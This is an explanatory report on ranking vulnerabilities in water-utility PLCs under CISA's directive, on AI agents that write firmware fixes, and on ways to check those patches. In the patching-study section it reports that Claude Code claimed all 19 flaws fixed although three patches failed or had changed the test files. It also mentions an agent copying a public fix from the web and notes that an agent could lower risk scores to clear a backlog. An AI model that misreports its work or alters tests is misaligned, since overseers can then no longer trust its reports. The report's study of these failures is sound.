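CISA publishes its answers to the last three for every CVE. The agency that owns the device has to answer the question about exposure. Together the answers give 16 combinations, each with a deadline:

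| Automatable? | Control gained | Not known exploited, not exposed | Not known exploited, exposed | Known exploited, not exposed | Known exploited, exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Partial | Next upgrade | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Total | Next upgrade | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days + triage |
| Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days | 3 days + triage | 3 days + triage |

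"Next upgrade" means the fix can wait for the device's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. "Triage" means checking whether an attacker has already broken in. The three-day cases are the flaws with at least three of the four risk factors, CISA's Chris Butera told reporters, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*.

Summaries of the table can be wrong. The security company Tenable says in *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) that the deadline is always three days for a flaw that is known to be exploited and gives attackers total control. CERT/CC's table gives 14 days for such a flaw if the device is not exposed and attackers cannot automate the attack. An agent should look up the deadline in the table rather than in a summary, though an ordinary program can do this just as well. Agents are more useful for the inventory and for working out whether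 a device is exposed.

Agencies that do not know whether a device is exposed must treat it as exposed, according to the software company Automox, so a gap in the inventory can turn a 60-day deadline into a three-day one. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) points out that the deadlines include weekends and holidays. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, explains that taking a system off the internet can also move its deadline.

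Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt these deadlines. The law firm Wiley Rein calls them "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), but Butera expects agencies to meet them. Urgent cases will probably be few. Tenable reports that when CISA tried the method at one large agency, about 1% of the vulnerabilities on the agency's systems needed a fix within three days and over 60% could wait for the next upgrade.

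### Whom the directive binds, and how it treats OT

The directive binds federal civilian agencies and covers systems that other organisations run for them. It does not cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems. It does not bind a town's water utility, but CISA (2026) recommends the approach to any organisation. WaterISAC shared a summary with the water sector in *CISA Updates Vulnerability Prioritization Amid Accelerating Threat Landscape (BOD 26-04)* (2026).

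Nozomi reads the directive as covering OT wherever it is part of an agency's information system. But the four factors are the same for a PLC and a laptop, and none of them concerns what the device controls. Two pumping stations with the same PLC and the same flaw would therefore get the same deadline, even if one had a tank with eight hours of water and the other fed the town directly. A crash at the second station would cut off the water at once.

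The deadlines also depend on a patch being available. Wiley Rein notes that the directive does not address flaws without a patch, and says agencies should contact CISA if they have severe difficulty installing one. Such cases will be common among old controllers. Claroty, which sells products that protect industrial equipment, considers the find-and-patch approach untenable in OT.

Even checking a controller for intruders is difficult. According to Inside Privacy, CISA tells agencies in its guidance to collect evidence before they patch, including data in memory that is lost when the power goes off. Loading new firmware restarts the station's PLC and could destroy that evidence, and few utilities have the tools to copy a PLC's memory while it runs.

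In October 2026 an industry coalition asked CISA for a directive specifically on federal OT (Starks, 2026, *Here’s how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*). The coalition wants baseline security requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security*). New rules might not achieve much on their own, since government auditors say agencies have not taken the OT security steps already required of them.

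### Rankings made for OT

Dragos sorts industrial flaws into three groups. "Now" flaws need immediate action. "Next" flaws can wait for the next maintenance cycle, or the owner can deal with them through compensating measures. "Never" flaws do not justify any work. In 2025, 3% of flaws were "Now", 71% were "Next" and 27% were "Never" (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). The "Now" figure is 2% in the press release.

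OT owners can have good reason to leave a known flaw unfixed forever. If a PLC accepts a stop command from anyone on its network, a flaw that lets the same people crash it adds little to what they can already do. The owner would do better to spend the time controlling who can reach the PLC.

Dragos's "Now" share and the 1% that CISA found at one agency are similar in size but measure different things. Dragos classifies published industrial flaws, whereas CISA counted every occurrence of a flaw on the agency's systems. More importantly, Dragos's "Next" group lets the owner work to the plant's own schedule and use protections other than a patch, so it suits a plant with one maintenance window a year much better than a 14-day deadline does.

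Nozomi's product instead scores each device based on how critical it is and which protections already surround it, and owners can change the weights. This would give the station with a tank a different score from the one without. But two plants could score the same PLC very differently, and an agent that can adjust the weights could clear a backlog by lowering scores without fixing anything.

Severity scores alone are a poor guide to which flaws to fix first. EmberOT, another OT security company, found that of 2,203 industrial flaws rated high or critical in 2024 and 2025, attackers are confirmed to have used only 29, or 1.3%. The true number is probably higher, because plants with little monitoring miss attacks and some of the flaws are recent. Exploits for industrial devices may also soon take less expert work than they did in those years. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that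 the other 2,174 flaws are safe.

### Ranking the station's flaw

If the cellular router forwards web requests from the internet to the PLC, the device is exposed. An attack takes one request and no password, so attackers can probably automate it. The technical impact is total if the flaw lets an attacker run code, but partial if it only allows a crash. If the router instead accepts only users who log in through a controlled gateway, the flaw is unchanged, but the device no longer counts as exposed under CERT/CC's definition.

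| What attackers can do with the flaw | On the internet | Behind the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Run code; no known attacks | 3 days | 60 days |
| Only crash the PLC; no known attacks | 14 days | 60 days |
| Run code; known attacks | 3 days + triage | 3 days + triage |
| Only crash the PLC; known attacks | 3 days | 14 days |

The utility isn't bound by these deadlines, but they are a reasonable starting point. Because the web interface is on the internet and a crash alone would stop both pumps, the utility should treat the flaw as urgent even if CISA rates the impact as partial. It would probably fit Dragos's description of a "Now" flaw. In April 2026, the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* warned of attacks on internet-facing PLCs that had disrupted operations and cost victims money. Palo Alto Networks' *Intelligence-Driven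 Active Defense Report 2026* counts nearly 20 million OT-related devices visible on the internet.

If the maker has already released new firmware, the utility can install it within three days because the tank's supply will easily last through the restart, though there will be little time for testing. If not, the utility can still close the internet connection the same day, which extends the deadline from three days to 60.

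Behind the gateway, the flaw looks more like a "Next". But the 60 days depend on the gateway keeping attackers out, and 73% of all incidents Dragos has responded to involved stolen credentials for remote-access systems of this kind. The security company runZero also says that the meaning of "exposed" is still debated. An agent that traces the station's network should therefore report whether the flaw is exposed, who can log in to the gateway, and whether a password alone is enough.

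A finding of no known attacks needs the same caution. Dragos describes several cases in which it told a vendor that attackers were using a flaw, then waited more than 90 days for public disclosure while attacks continued elsewhere. Until disclosure, the utility would have no CVE to match, and an agent checking the station's PLC against the catalogue every hour would still report no known attacks.

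## Writing the fix

Once the utility ranks the flaw in the PLC's web interface as urgent, someone has to write the fix. AI agents already write fixes for ordinary software, and large companies use them. An agent needs the source code, the tools that build the program and somewhere safe to run it. A PLC's maker should have all three. The owner usually has only the compiled firmware. The engineer who maintains the control program has its source code, but often no way for an agent to build or test it.

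### How a repair agent works

If the maker gave the station's flaw to a repair agent, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The agent reproduces the flaw by sending an overlong request to a test copy of the firmware, and keeps the crash report.
2. It looks for the cause by following the field from the network code to the line that copies it into memory.
3. It proposes a change to the source code.
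4. It builds the firmware with the change.
5. It sends the same request again and runs the maker's ordinary tests.
6. If anything fails, it reads the error messages and returns to step 2 or 3.

Finding the cause can be difficult because a program may crash far from the mistake. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes a crash report that showed a write past the end of a block of memory. Google's repair agent, CodeMender, traced the crash to another part of the program, which incorrectly tracked nested elements in an XML file.

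An agent can easily propose a fix that is almost right. At the station, doubling the 256-byte space that the field overflows would keep the original request from crashing the PLC, but a longer one would still crash it. Rejecting every request over 256 bytes would stop the attack but probably also break the status pages, since a normal request contains much more than one field. A better fix checks the field's length just before the copy and returns an error if it exceeds 255 bytes, which leaves room for the byte that marks the end of a string in C. The agent should then look for the same unchecked copy elsewhere in the firmware.

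### Pipelines, single agents and teams

Developers can give the model more or less control over these steps. Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*, compared four designs:

- A fixed pipeline always runs the same steps in the same order and calls the model only to write the patch.
- A single agent chooses its own next step from a set of tools for searching, editing, undoing and testing.
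- A team divides the work among agents that collect code, diagnose, plan, write, test and reflect on failures. They share one record of the job.
- A general coding agent, here Anthropic's Claude Code, has no special design for patching. It can write its own scripts and run them.

The researchers tried each design on 19 flaws in six large Java projects. Each design received the source code, a proof of vulnerability, test scripts and the code change that had introduced the flaw. The code change helps a lot, but a maker may not have it for firmware written twelve years ago. The researchers counted a patch as correct if it stopped the crash and passed the project's tests.

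| Design | Fixed with GPT-5 | Fixed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Median tokens per fix, GPT-5 | Median tokens per fix, Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | 12 of 19 | 10 of 19 | 8,000 | 37,000 |
| Single agent | 12 of 19 | 13 of 19 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Team of agents | 13 of 19 | 8 of 19 | 92,000 | 111,000 |
| Claude Code | Not tested | 16 of 19 | Not tested | 179,000 |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and providers usually charge by the token. The medians are calculated from the study's figures for individual flaws. They leave out failed attempts and the few flaws that at most one system fixed.

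Claude Code did best with the same model as the designs it beat, so its freedom to choose its own methods probably helped. But 19 flaws are too few to separate 12 fixes from 13, and even the gap between 13 and 16 could be luck. Xu and colleagues conclude that design and the number of iterations matter more than the model alone. This is hard to accept in full, because in their own tests changing the model cut the team's fixes from 13 to 8. Both models are also more than a year old.

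Claude Code's successful fixes took 3 to 12 minutes despite the extra tokens, while the fixed pipeline with GPT-5 took 5 to 81 minutes. Building and testing can take longer than the model's own work, and this would matter even more for firmware that somebody has to load onto a real PLC.

Claude Code also reported that it had fixed all 19 flaws. When the researchers ran the full tests themselves, three of its patches either failed or had changed the test files. One failure involved a loop that counted the colons in a server address. Each search started from the beginning of the address, so the program kept finding the same colon and never left the loop. Claude Code made a change, decided it was enough and stopped before trying every proof of vulnerability. The GPT-5 team fixed the loop by starting each search just after the previous colon. In a PLC, a loop like this could overrun the watchdog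 limit and stop both pumps, so a maker shouldn't accept an agent's own report that a patch works.

### The strongest results on real software

The largest public test of repair without human help is the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The organisers planted 70 flaws in real open-source programs. Together, the finalists found 54 and patched 43, according to Xu and colleagues. DARPA's own summary, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), reports an average cost of about $152 per task. It also reports that the systems found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and patched 11 of them.

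The systems ran without human help during the contest, but the teams had spent about two years building them, and the organisers had prepared every program so that it would build and run. For PLC firmware, that preparation could be most of the work. The finalists later released their systems as open source, so a maker can at least start from a working design.

CodeMender has a longer record with software that people depend on. In CodeMender's first six months, open-source projects accepted 72 of its fixes, some in programs as large as 4.5 million lines. Google's researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. Popa and Flynn don't say how many patches the projects turned down, so we can't tell how often CodeMender writes an acceptable fix.

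Google has since widened access to CodeMender while keeping people in the process. *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026) announced its release to customers, whose developers must approve each patch. Google also connected it to OSS-Fuzz, a free service that searches open-source programs for flaws by feeding them unexpected inputs. There, CodeMender writes patches only for memory-safety flaws in C and C++, the kind the station has. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) explains that Google engineers review each patch during the trial and that projects that ban AI-written code receive no patches. *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November CodeMender was still in preview, and that Google had just added human checks before CodeMender writes files or runs commands on a developer's machine.

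PortGPT does a narrower job that may suit industrial equipment better. It takes a fix that developers have written for a new version of a program and adapts it to an older version, which programmers call backporting. Lbath and colleagues report that Linux maintainers merged every kernel backport that PortGPT's developers submitted. *PortGPT* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the number as nine and reports a 62% success rate on 146 harder cases. People wrote the original fixes, the agent did the tedious work of adapting them, and people reviewed the results.

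OpenAI's Defense Factory has the most impressive figure but the least detail to support it. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote all of the patches, and engineers later rolled back 0.53% of the fixes. Lbath and colleagues class Defense Factory as a pipeline for partners, but OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes an operation on OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI doesn't say how many fixes there were. A patch is also rolled back only when somebody notices a problem, so one that left its flaw in place unnoticed would still count as a success. People did a large share of the work. More than 250 took part in the initial sprint, and people still review consequential changes. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* places human review and authorised deployment before the retest of the installed fix. The staff also found that some merged patches had not reached every machine, even though OpenAI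 controls them all. A PLC maker controls none of its customers' devices, so it should expect a much wider gap between the patches it merges and those its customers install.

Patch the Planet, a programme for open-source projects, leaves even more of the work to people. An engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spends a week on each project, and the company's staff write and submit fixes. Maintainers merged 69% of the patches, according to Lbath and colleagues.

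*Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026) describes the other extreme, Google's FlowAgent, which repairs failing tests rather than security flaws. It starts without a request and publishes a fix that the developer only has to preview and apply. An agent can therefore do nearly everything up to approval when the code, the tests and the developer are all in one place. Security work seems to be heading the same way, but more slowly. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that defensive agents are less autonomous than offensive ones, often because a person must approve what they do.

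### The maker with source code

The maker's case is the closest of the three industrial cases to ordinary software. Firmware is mostly C or C++, which the repair agents handle well, and the maker can crash a PLC on a test bench without stopping a customer's pumps. The station's flaw would be easy for a current agent to fix, provided the maker can set up a build-and-test loop.

That setup is the main obstacle. Old firmware may need a particular version of a licensed compiler that runs on one ageing computer. The program is also written to run on the PLC's own chips, so the agent needs either an emulator (software that imitates the hardware) or a real PLC that it can reload and restart by itself. Setting up test environments also held back OpenAI's work on its own online services, and staff had to learn to tell whether a flaw had not appeared or the test had not run properly.

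A maker may also lack some of the source code. Many makers buy their runtime or network software from a supplier and receive it in compiled form. If the unchecked copy is in that software, the maker has to wait for the supplier to fix it, and so does every other maker that uses the same component. If the supplier has closed, or the maker has lost the code, the maker is hardly better off than an owner.

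A maker often has to add a fix to several firmware versions, because plants avoid moving to versions with new functions. PortGPT does this job for Linux. A similar tool would be valuable to a PLC maker, which could give the station a small fix for its present version instead of a large upgrade that the utility would have to test from scratch.

Agents can also remove a whole class of flaws at once. Popa and Flynn had CodeMender annotate parts of libwebp, a widely used image library, so that the compiler adds a check wherever the program might read or write outside its allotted memory. These checks would have blocked the code execution in a past attack on iPhones. A PLC maker should be more careful with this method, because the checks take time in every scan cycle and a failed check normally stops the program. The checks would prevent an attacker from taking control of the station's PLC, but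 the same request would still crash it and stop both pumps. To prevent the crash, the maker would need to add code that rejects the bad request and keeps the program running.

The best time to fix firmware is before release, because owners then have no patch to install. *Using AI agents to secure Google infrastructure* (Lagar-Cavilla and Ranganathan, 2026) reports that the infrastructure team's agents scan every change to its code and stop hundreds of flaws a month from reaching the code base. A PLC maker would face no technical barrier to doing the same for new code.

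There is little public evidence that PLC makers have started using AI agents for this work. Google quotes Salesforce, Robinhood, Palo Alto Networks and Thales as CodeMender customers, and OpenAI gives Cloudflare, Ramp and Google as examples of similar work. None of these companies is known for making PLCs. Some makers may use frontier models privately, but an owner shouldn't assume that theirs does. A utility could ask its maker whether it uses agents to search the firmware, and how long it takes to release a fix.

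### The owner with only a binary

The utility has the firmware as a binary, the compiled form that the processor runs. Names, comments and most of the program's structure are gone. Engineers can still change the firmware by micropatching, altering a few instructions and leaving the rest of the file unchanged.

To micropatch the station, an agent could use a decompiler, which turns machine instructions back into rough source code, to find the routine that copies the field. It would replace the routine's first few instructions with a jump to unused memory. There it would place a short length check, followed by the displaced instructions and a jump back. If the field is too long, the new code would return an error instead of copying it. The check would add far less than a millisecond to the 20-millisecond scan cycle.

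It is difficult to prove that nothing else has changed. The new code must leave every stored value unchanged, and the "unused" memory must really be unused. A crude micropatch would be safer here. It could change the instruction that starts the web interface so that the interface never runs, but the technicians would then lose their status pages.

DARPA's Assured Micropatching programme aimed to make such repairs practical for old software in critical systems, including software whose source code or build process has been lost. "Assured" refers to evidence that the patch does not break the program's other functions. Automatic repair of binaries is older than today's language models. In DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, systems such as Mayhem worked entirely on binaries, as Xu and colleagues recount. They used automated testing and mathematical analysis of the program. But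 the contest used small programs written for a simplified operating system, so it doesn't show that the same methods would work on a PLC.

The evidence for AI agents is also thinner here. Shahriar and colleagues found that research on security agents concentrates on text and source code and covers binaries much less. Forescout's experiment offers hints both for and against using agents, since Claude managed to work on a WAGO controller without its source code but later ruined the device. An attack is also easier to check than a patch, because it only has to work once, while a patched PLC has to run the pumps correctly for years.

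Even a perfect micropatch may be impossible to install. Many newer PLCs accept only firmware with the maker's digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Changing even one byte of the firmware makes the signature invalid. To get past the check, the owner would have to defeat a protection that also keeps out attackers' firmware, which would not be worth the added risk. Older PLCs may have no such check, so both owners and intruders could load modified firmware.

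An owner who micropatches a PLC may also lose support, since the maker could reasonably refuse to diagnose a device running code it has never seen. The next official update would overwrite the micropatch too. For most owners, the best use of an agent's binary analysis is therefore to send the maker a precise report with a suggested fix. Micropatching makes more sense when the maker no longer exists, because the owner has no support to lose.

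### The engineer changing control logic

The utility can change the control program without the maker's signature, and it has a copy of the ladder diagram to work from. Changing the program can't repair the web interface, because that flaw is in the firmware, but it can make the program harder to abuse.

For example, the operator screen sends the PLC the tank level at which a pump should start. An intruder who sets this level to zero could let the tank run dry. The engineer could add one line of structured text that keeps the value between 1.5 and 3 metres, whatever the screen sends:

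`StartLevel := LIMIT(1.5, RequestedLevel, 3.0);`

The line has to run in every scan cycle, before the pump logic reads `StartLevel`, because the PLC handles network traffic between passes of the program and an intruder might overwrite the value directly. The limits also have to suit this tank, and an agent can't work them out from the code. If a model guessed an upper limit of 3 metres for a tank that normally starts filling at 4, the fix would cause a shortage even without an intruder.

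Language models can write structured text, although the measured results are modest and fairly old. *LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024) describes a user-guided pipeline in which a language model writes the program, a grammar checker and a compiler return errors, and a model checker tests whether the program can break stated rules. The pipeline raised the share of successful programs from 47% to 72%, and the average expert rating of the code from 2.25 to 7.75 out of 10. Current models would probably do better. But the test covered writing new programs, whereas an engineer repairing a program wants to change one behaviour and keep everything else the same.

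Control systems also lack most of what makes agents effective on ordinary software. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel list C, Java and Python among CodeMender's languages, but no PLC language. Ladder diagrams are graphical, and each maker's engineering software tends to save them in its own format. That software is often designed to be operated with a mouse, so an agent may be unable to build the program and read the errors. Few control programs come with automated tests. An owner could remove some of these obstacles by exporting the program as text and writing down what the station must always do, such as "never run both pumps against a closed valve". This would also help human engineers.

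### Who may issue a fix

In practice, the right to issue a fix follows the ability to build and support it:

| What needs fixing | Who can issue the fix | What usually stops anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware, maker still active | The maker | Missing source code, signatures, loss of support |
| A supplier's component inside the firmware | The supplier, then the maker | The maker has only a compiled copy |
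| Firmware, maker gone | A specialist, with a micropatch | Signatures, lack of proof that the patch is safe |
| Control program | The owner or integrator | Passwords, contracts, lost project files |

In *Top System v Belgium* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a lawful buyer may decompile a program to correct errors that affect its operation, subject to any conditions in the contract. It is less clear whether a security flaw counts as such an error when the equipment runs normally. US law restricts bypassing software locks. In 2024 the authorities considered a repair exemption for commercial and industrial equipment, but granted one only for certain food-preparation machines. A separate exemption covers good-faith security research. An owner who wants to alter protected firmware needs legal advice before an agent starts work.

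Makers have had few general duties to supply patches, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, is changing that. The act covers most hardware and software with a data connection, including PLCs. Under the adopted text, a maker must deal with flaws throughout a support period of at least five years, unless the product is likely to be used for less time. It must supply security updates without delay and free of charge, although it can agree otherwise with a business that buys a tailor-made product. Each update must remain available for at least ten years. A maker that finds a flaw in a supplier's component must tell the supplier, and share its fix if it has written one.

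Five years is short for equipment that often runs for 10 to 15. The Act says that the support period should reflect how long people are likely to use the product, and notes that industrial control systems often stay in service much longer. Makers still choose the period, so a buyer should compare it with the planned life of the plant before signing.

These duties apply from 11 December 2027 and generally don't cover products already on the market unless someone substantially modifies them. They therefore wouldn't cover the station's PLC even if it were in the EU, and the PLC's maker could stop issuing firmware whenever its contracts allow.

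The reporting duty is broader and covers even products sold years ago. From 11 September 2026, the Act requires makers to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. They must also inform affected users. This could shorten the delay that Dragos describes, in which attacks continue for months before anyone publishes the flaw, but the utility would still need a patch.

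## Checking that a patch is correct

Suppose the maker's agent has written new firmware for the station's PLC and reports that the flaw is gone. Before anyone loads the firmware, the maker has to establish, with separate checks for each, that the patch removes the cause of the flaw, that everything else behaves as before, and that every scan cycle still finishes on time.

Researchers who test AI-written patches rarely measure timing, because a slightly slower program seldom matters in ordinary software.

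### Replaying the known attack

The easiest check is to send the proof of vulnerability to the patched program. If the PLC still crashes, the patch has failed and needs no further testing. If it keeps running, the maker knows the patch stops this one request.

If the web interface fails to start in the patched firmware, a replayed attack request does no harm, and a careless test records a success. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts replays into "reproduced", "blocked" and "inconclusive", and gives a patch no credit for a test that times out or fails to build. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) also requires the attack to work on the old program, fail on the patched one and work again once the patch is removed. All 23 patches in that study's small trial passed, but the study warns that this does not measure whether patches are correct in general.

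A patch can pass an honest replay and still leave the flaw in place. Suppose the agent adds this check to the station's firmware:

```c
char name[256];

if (strlen(field) > 256)   /* the patch */
    return ERROR;

strcpy(name, field);
```

The patched firmware rejects the known attack, which sends a field of 2,000 characters, but it still accepts a field of exactly 256. `strcpy` copies those characters plus the end-of-string byte, so it writes 257 bytes into a 256-byte space and overwrites one byte of adjacent memory. An attacker can now do much less damage, and changing `> 256` to `> 255` in the length check would fix the remaining overflow.

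Experienced developers make the same kind of mistake. Iranmanesh and colleagues describe plexus-utils, a library that unpacks archives for Java projects. A malicious archive could write files outside the destination folder. In 2016 the maintainers added a check that each file's full path starts with the folder's path. If the folder is `/tmp/x/target`, the check stops a file bound for `/tmp/x/escape.txt` but not one bound for `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`, which also starts with `/tmp/x/target`. The maintainers closed the gap more than nine years later by including the slash after the folder's name in the comparison.

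Replay also requires a working proof, which many published flaws lack. In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) had agents try to rebuild the vulnerable program and write an exploit for each of 841 published flaws. The agents succeeded with 428, at an average of $2.77 per flaw. In an earlier project, human experts spent about ten hours on each Linux flaw. The agents could usually download the program's source code, but a PLC owner cannot download the source code for a PLC.

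### Running the old tests

Developers run a project's existing tests, called regression tests, to see whether a change has broken anything. These tests cover only what somebody thought to test. The code around a security flaw is often poorly tested, which may be why the flaw survived.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) measured how much these tests miss. The study collected 112 old bugs from 84 projects, along with the new tests that developers added when they fixed each bug. These new tests try inputs close to the flaw.

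One bug was in PHP's `range()` function, which produces a list of numbers. Calling `range(9.9, [])` crashed the program. A cautious patch could add a check at the point of the crash that raises an error if either argument isn't a string. This stops the crash and passes all of PHP's old tests, but it breaks the valid call `range(9.9, '0')`, a mistake that only the developers' new test caught.

| Model | Stops the known crash | Passes the old tests | Passes the developers' new tests |
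|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

About a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash failed the new tests. Nearly every patch passed the old tests, including patches that didn't stop the crash, so those tests were almost useless for telling good patches from bad ones. Some of the patches that failed the new tests may be sound but handle an unusual input differently than the developers chose to. An owner would still want to know about that difference before loading the patch.

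Giving an agent the proof helps it pass the replay much more than it helps it write a correct patch. For bugs in Go code, Sonnet 4.0 stopped 69% of crashes without seeing the proof and 95% after reading it. The share of patches that passed the developers' new tests rose only from 42% to 48%.

Results like these may also overstate the agents' ability, because the flaws are old and their fixes are public. Le and colleagues saw one agent search the web for the official fix and copy its approach, then blocked web access. A PLC maker's source code is usually secret, so an agent is less likely to have seen the fix.

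Old firmware may have few tests. *cve bench*, a benchmark of 20 flaws, found that many fixes for ordinary software also arrive without them. It had a model write a test from the advisory, the old code and the fix, and kept the test only if it failed before the fix and passed after it. A PLC maker could do the same cheaply. The model that writes the tests shouldn't be the one that wrote the patch, or it may repeat the same misunderstanding in both.

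### Fuzzing the patched program

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and checking for errors. A fuzzer that starts from the station's known attack would try many field lengths and probably reach 256 within seconds. One misplaced byte might not crash the PLC, so the maker should run the test on a build with a sanitizer, a tool that reports any access outside the permitted memory.

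*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used fuzzing to retest agents' patches for 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. For each flaw, the researchers fuzzed the vulnerable program twice for ten minutes each time and collected crashing and harmless inputs. A patch had to stop every crash, pass the project's tests, and produce the same output on the harmless inputs as a reference patch that the researchers had checked by hand.

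| Agent | Stops the known crash | Stops all crashing inputs | Keeps correct behaviour | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Atlantis, from the AI Cyber Challenge | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |

Replay makes the two OpenHands agents look almost equal, although the newer model wrote many more correct patches. A maker that chooses an agent by replay results would miss this difference.

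Many of the incorrect patches changed the wrong part of the code. In mruby, a version of the Ruby language, the compiler sometimes packed a function's arguments incorrectly, and the program crashed later when it tried to read them. The agent added a check where the program crashed but didn't fix the compiler. Similar calls still crashed, and some harmless ones silently used the wrong arguments. In a PLC, a silent error like this could be worse than a crash, because the watchdog would not react to a wrong value that arrives on time.

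*PatchBench* is harder than ordinary repair work because Shen and colleagues chose only flaws whose cause is away from where the program crashes. Agents would probably do better on the station's flaw, where the missing check belongs beside the faulty copy operation.

Iranmanesh and colleagues replaced the fuzzer with a second agent that attacks each patch. Once a patch blocks the original exploit, this agent looks for a new way to exploit the same flaw. If it finds one, the repair agent has to block that too, and the attack repeats for up to four rounds. The attacking agent found at least one new exploit in 41 of 101 runs.

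The researchers tested the patches against other exploits that neither agent had seen. Of the exploits that the official fix blocks, a single repair attempt blocked 78.1% and the full system blocked 84.7%. The cost rose from $0.45 to $2.09 per flaw, which is negligible compared with the cost of a wasted trip to a pumping station. These figures come from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model, so a current one would probably write better patches. Whatever model a maker uses, it should also test patches against unseen exploits, because an agent can fit its patch to any test it has access to.

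### Human patches are often incomplete too

A 2017 study by Li and Paxson, cited by Lbath and colleagues, found that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Li, Shezan and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 12% of security patches are defective, including 5% that introduce new flaws.

This 7% can't fairly be compared with the 41% of agents' patches that a determined attacker got past, because people find gaps in old patches mostly by accident or when something goes wrong, while Iranmanesh and colleagues searched for them. They also wrote attacks by hand to test the official fixes, and for 40 of the 101 flaws, at least one attack still worked after the fix. Upstream developers later closed 14 of these gaps. The flaws aren't a random sample, but 7% is probably too low for human patches.

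The agents also missed different attacks than the human developers did. On average, the full system blocked 62.5% of the attacks that the official fixes let through, but let through about 15% of those they blocked. A maker could therefore benefit from comparing an agent's patch with an engineer's, even if it ships the engineer's.

### Comparing the old and new versions

Somebody has to write down the right answer for each regression test. A maker can avoid this by giving the old and new firmware the same inputs and looking for differences in the outputs. For the station, it could record a week of ordinary requests to the status pages, replay them to both versions, and compare the pages that come back.

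Sometimes a correct patch has to change the output for harmless inputs, as it did with mruby, whose old version handled some of them wrongly. Shen and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each patch with their reference patch, but a maker has no reference patch for a new flaw. So somebody has to look at each difference and decide whether the patch should have caused it.

Controllers also need long comparisons because they store data that affects what they do later. The station swaps its pumps once a day, so two firmware versions could match for 23 hours and then differ at the swap. The maker can shorten the wait by setting the clock forward, if the firmware takes its time from that clock.

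An owner without the source code can compare the old and patched firmware files. A small fix should leave most of the compiled code unchanged. If an agent finds changes throughout the file, the maker may have added functions or switched to another compiler. The owner should ask which before deciding how much to test.

### Review by a second model

A second model can read the patch and judge whether it removes the cause of the vulnerability. It can catch mistakes that the tests never reach, such as missing another routine in the firmware that makes the same unchecked copy. But this isn't clearly a stronger check than fuzzing, since the model may not run any code. Human experts can also review the patch, and *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes their judgment as usually reliable but too labour-intensive for today's backlogs.

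Lbath and colleagues report that a model judge agreed with a careful human reading in 85% of cases on one benchmark of real flaws. A maker can't tell from this figure how many bad patches the judge would let through. If 80 of 100 patches were right, a judge that accepted all 80 and 15 of the 20 wrong ones would agree with the human reading in 85 cases. So would a judge that rejected all 20 wrong patches and 15 of the right ones. The second judge would waste some work, but the first would be almost worthless as a safeguard. A maker should therefore ask both how often a judge accepts wrong patches and how often it rejects right ones.

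A model can judge patches more reliably when people first spell out what a good patch must do. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a method in which a model drafts a marking guide from the bug report and the correct patch, two experts refine it, and another model judges patches against it. This works well for grading agents on old flaws, but nobody has the correct patch for a new flaw. An engineer could still write a short guide based on the cause of the flaw, such as "no field of any length may write outside its space, and the status pages must still load".

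### Formal proof

A formal proof covers every input within stated limits, while testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries. One kind of proof that takes fairly little work uses a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions or shows that there are none. At the station, the maker could use the solver to look for a field that passes the new check but still overflows the space. The solver would find a field of length 256 for the faulty patch above, and would prove that no such field exists for the corrected one. *SoK: Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists ExtractFix as a repair tool that checks its patches this way. Other tools run a code scanner again after the patch, which is easier but proves less.

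Proofs about whole programs used to take too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026). Yao's *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (May 2026) still described such proofs as rare in production.

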